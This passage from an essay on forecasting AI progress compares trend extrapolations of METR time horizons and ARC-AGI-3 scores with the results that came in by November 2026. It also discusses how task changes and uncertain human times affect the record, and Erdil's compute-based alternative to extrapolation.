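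Estimates of the recent rate also varied. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Starting from one hour in March 2025, these rates give 23, 10 and 7 hours for November 2026. He had also seen fairly good arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025, but the models fell well short. Extending the recent trend would have given a better forecast than expecting that jump.

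Forecasters had a reason to expect the faster rate to last. The research group Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated at roughly the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check, and software tasks suit it well. A forecaster who knew this could have given the recent rate more weight, much as a Go forecaster could have after Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006.

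The same knowledge could suggest a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November.

Even a forecaster who works closely with the measure can misjudge how to revise a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. She had adjusted upward from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her guess much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours reported in November is close to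 her original guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

#### Whether the hours mean the same thing throughout

Changes to the tasks make the record harder to extend. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. The November update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, so the one-hour figure from 2025 and the 27-hour figure from 2026 come from different tests.

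The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affected all tasks equally would move the starting point and the end point together and cancel out of the forecast. But if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and real growth would be faster than the published rate. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

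Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derives from the trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. That gap would be longer if, as Naam finds, OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing more slowly than the trend.

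The November update shows such a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of 27 hours on checkable software tasks could therefore be accurate but still predict poorly when models will do research.

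Extending trends for these models can also greatly underestimate their progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. The same researchers had earlier fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026 and predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, was probably at 15 to 40 minutes, and even the low end of the paper's wider range was 8 minutes. Measured from April 2026 to the start of 2028, the lead-time ratio for the 7-minute forecast is below 0.4, a clear failure. The model had improved most on tasks that require many sequential steps.

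### ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that started near zero

Some cases have no earlier trend to extend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals players must discover by trial and error, without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

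Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Suppose a naive extrapolation made in March used two scores, 0.1% for the best model of a year earlier and 1% for the best model at the launch. A straight line gains 0.9 points a year and reaches 100% after 110 years. An exponential, which multiplies the score by ten each year, reaches it after two. The 100% result came in November, after only 0.006 of the time the straight line predicted and 0.33 of the time the exponential predicted, so both forecasts fail. The exponential forecast is also very sensitive to the first score.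 If that had been 0.5%, the curve would need more than six and a half years, and on a benchmark with few tasks the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% could be luck.

A forecast based on the previous benchmark in the series would have been closer, but still too slow. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that benchmark in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% by November 2026. Predicting the same 18-month wait for ARC-AGI-3 gives a ratio of 0.44. Nobody could have used this comparison in March 2026, because the second score did not exist yet.

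Part of the problem is that some scales can miss early progress. The percentage of games solved can stay near zero while models steadily improve at the skills they need, and then rise very quickly. Handicap games, by contrast, could measure the progress of Go programs even in 1991, when the programs were nearly 20 stones weaker than the best professionals. Elo ratings and time horizons also register weak performance, and METR's time-horizon record starts with a model that could manage tasks of about two seconds.

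In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extending past performance is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some competence. He thinks it fails badly for tasks that AI can barely do, because people then assume that future systems will resemble present ones with better scores. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which does not mention programming, mathematics or image generation, all prominent abilities of AI by 2025.

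Erdil proposes instead to estimate how hard a task is from the resources the human brain uses. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so learning a human's skills should need no more than about 10^24 operations. Training runs had passed that figure about two years before he wrote, so he concludes that AI still lacks a good enough learning algorithm.

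To estimate when somebody will find one, he takes the total computing evolution could have used, at most 10^45 operations, as an upper limit on the search. AI developers had used perhaps 10^30, at the high end of his range. He assumes the required amount is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 factors of ten between those numbers, and that by 2030 developers will multiply their total by 1,000. That covers three of the 15 factors, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

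ARC-AGI-3 supports his criticism of extrapolation, because a score near zero did not mean that success was far away. It supports his alternative less well, because the brain estimate applies to every mental task and so cannot distinguish a benchmark that models would master in eight months from one that would take ten years. Forecasts based on what a task requires also have a mixed record in games. Hearn's calculation of the computing needed for Go gave 2040, 24 years too late, and Bellman's argument from the structure of checkers gave a date more than 30 years too early.
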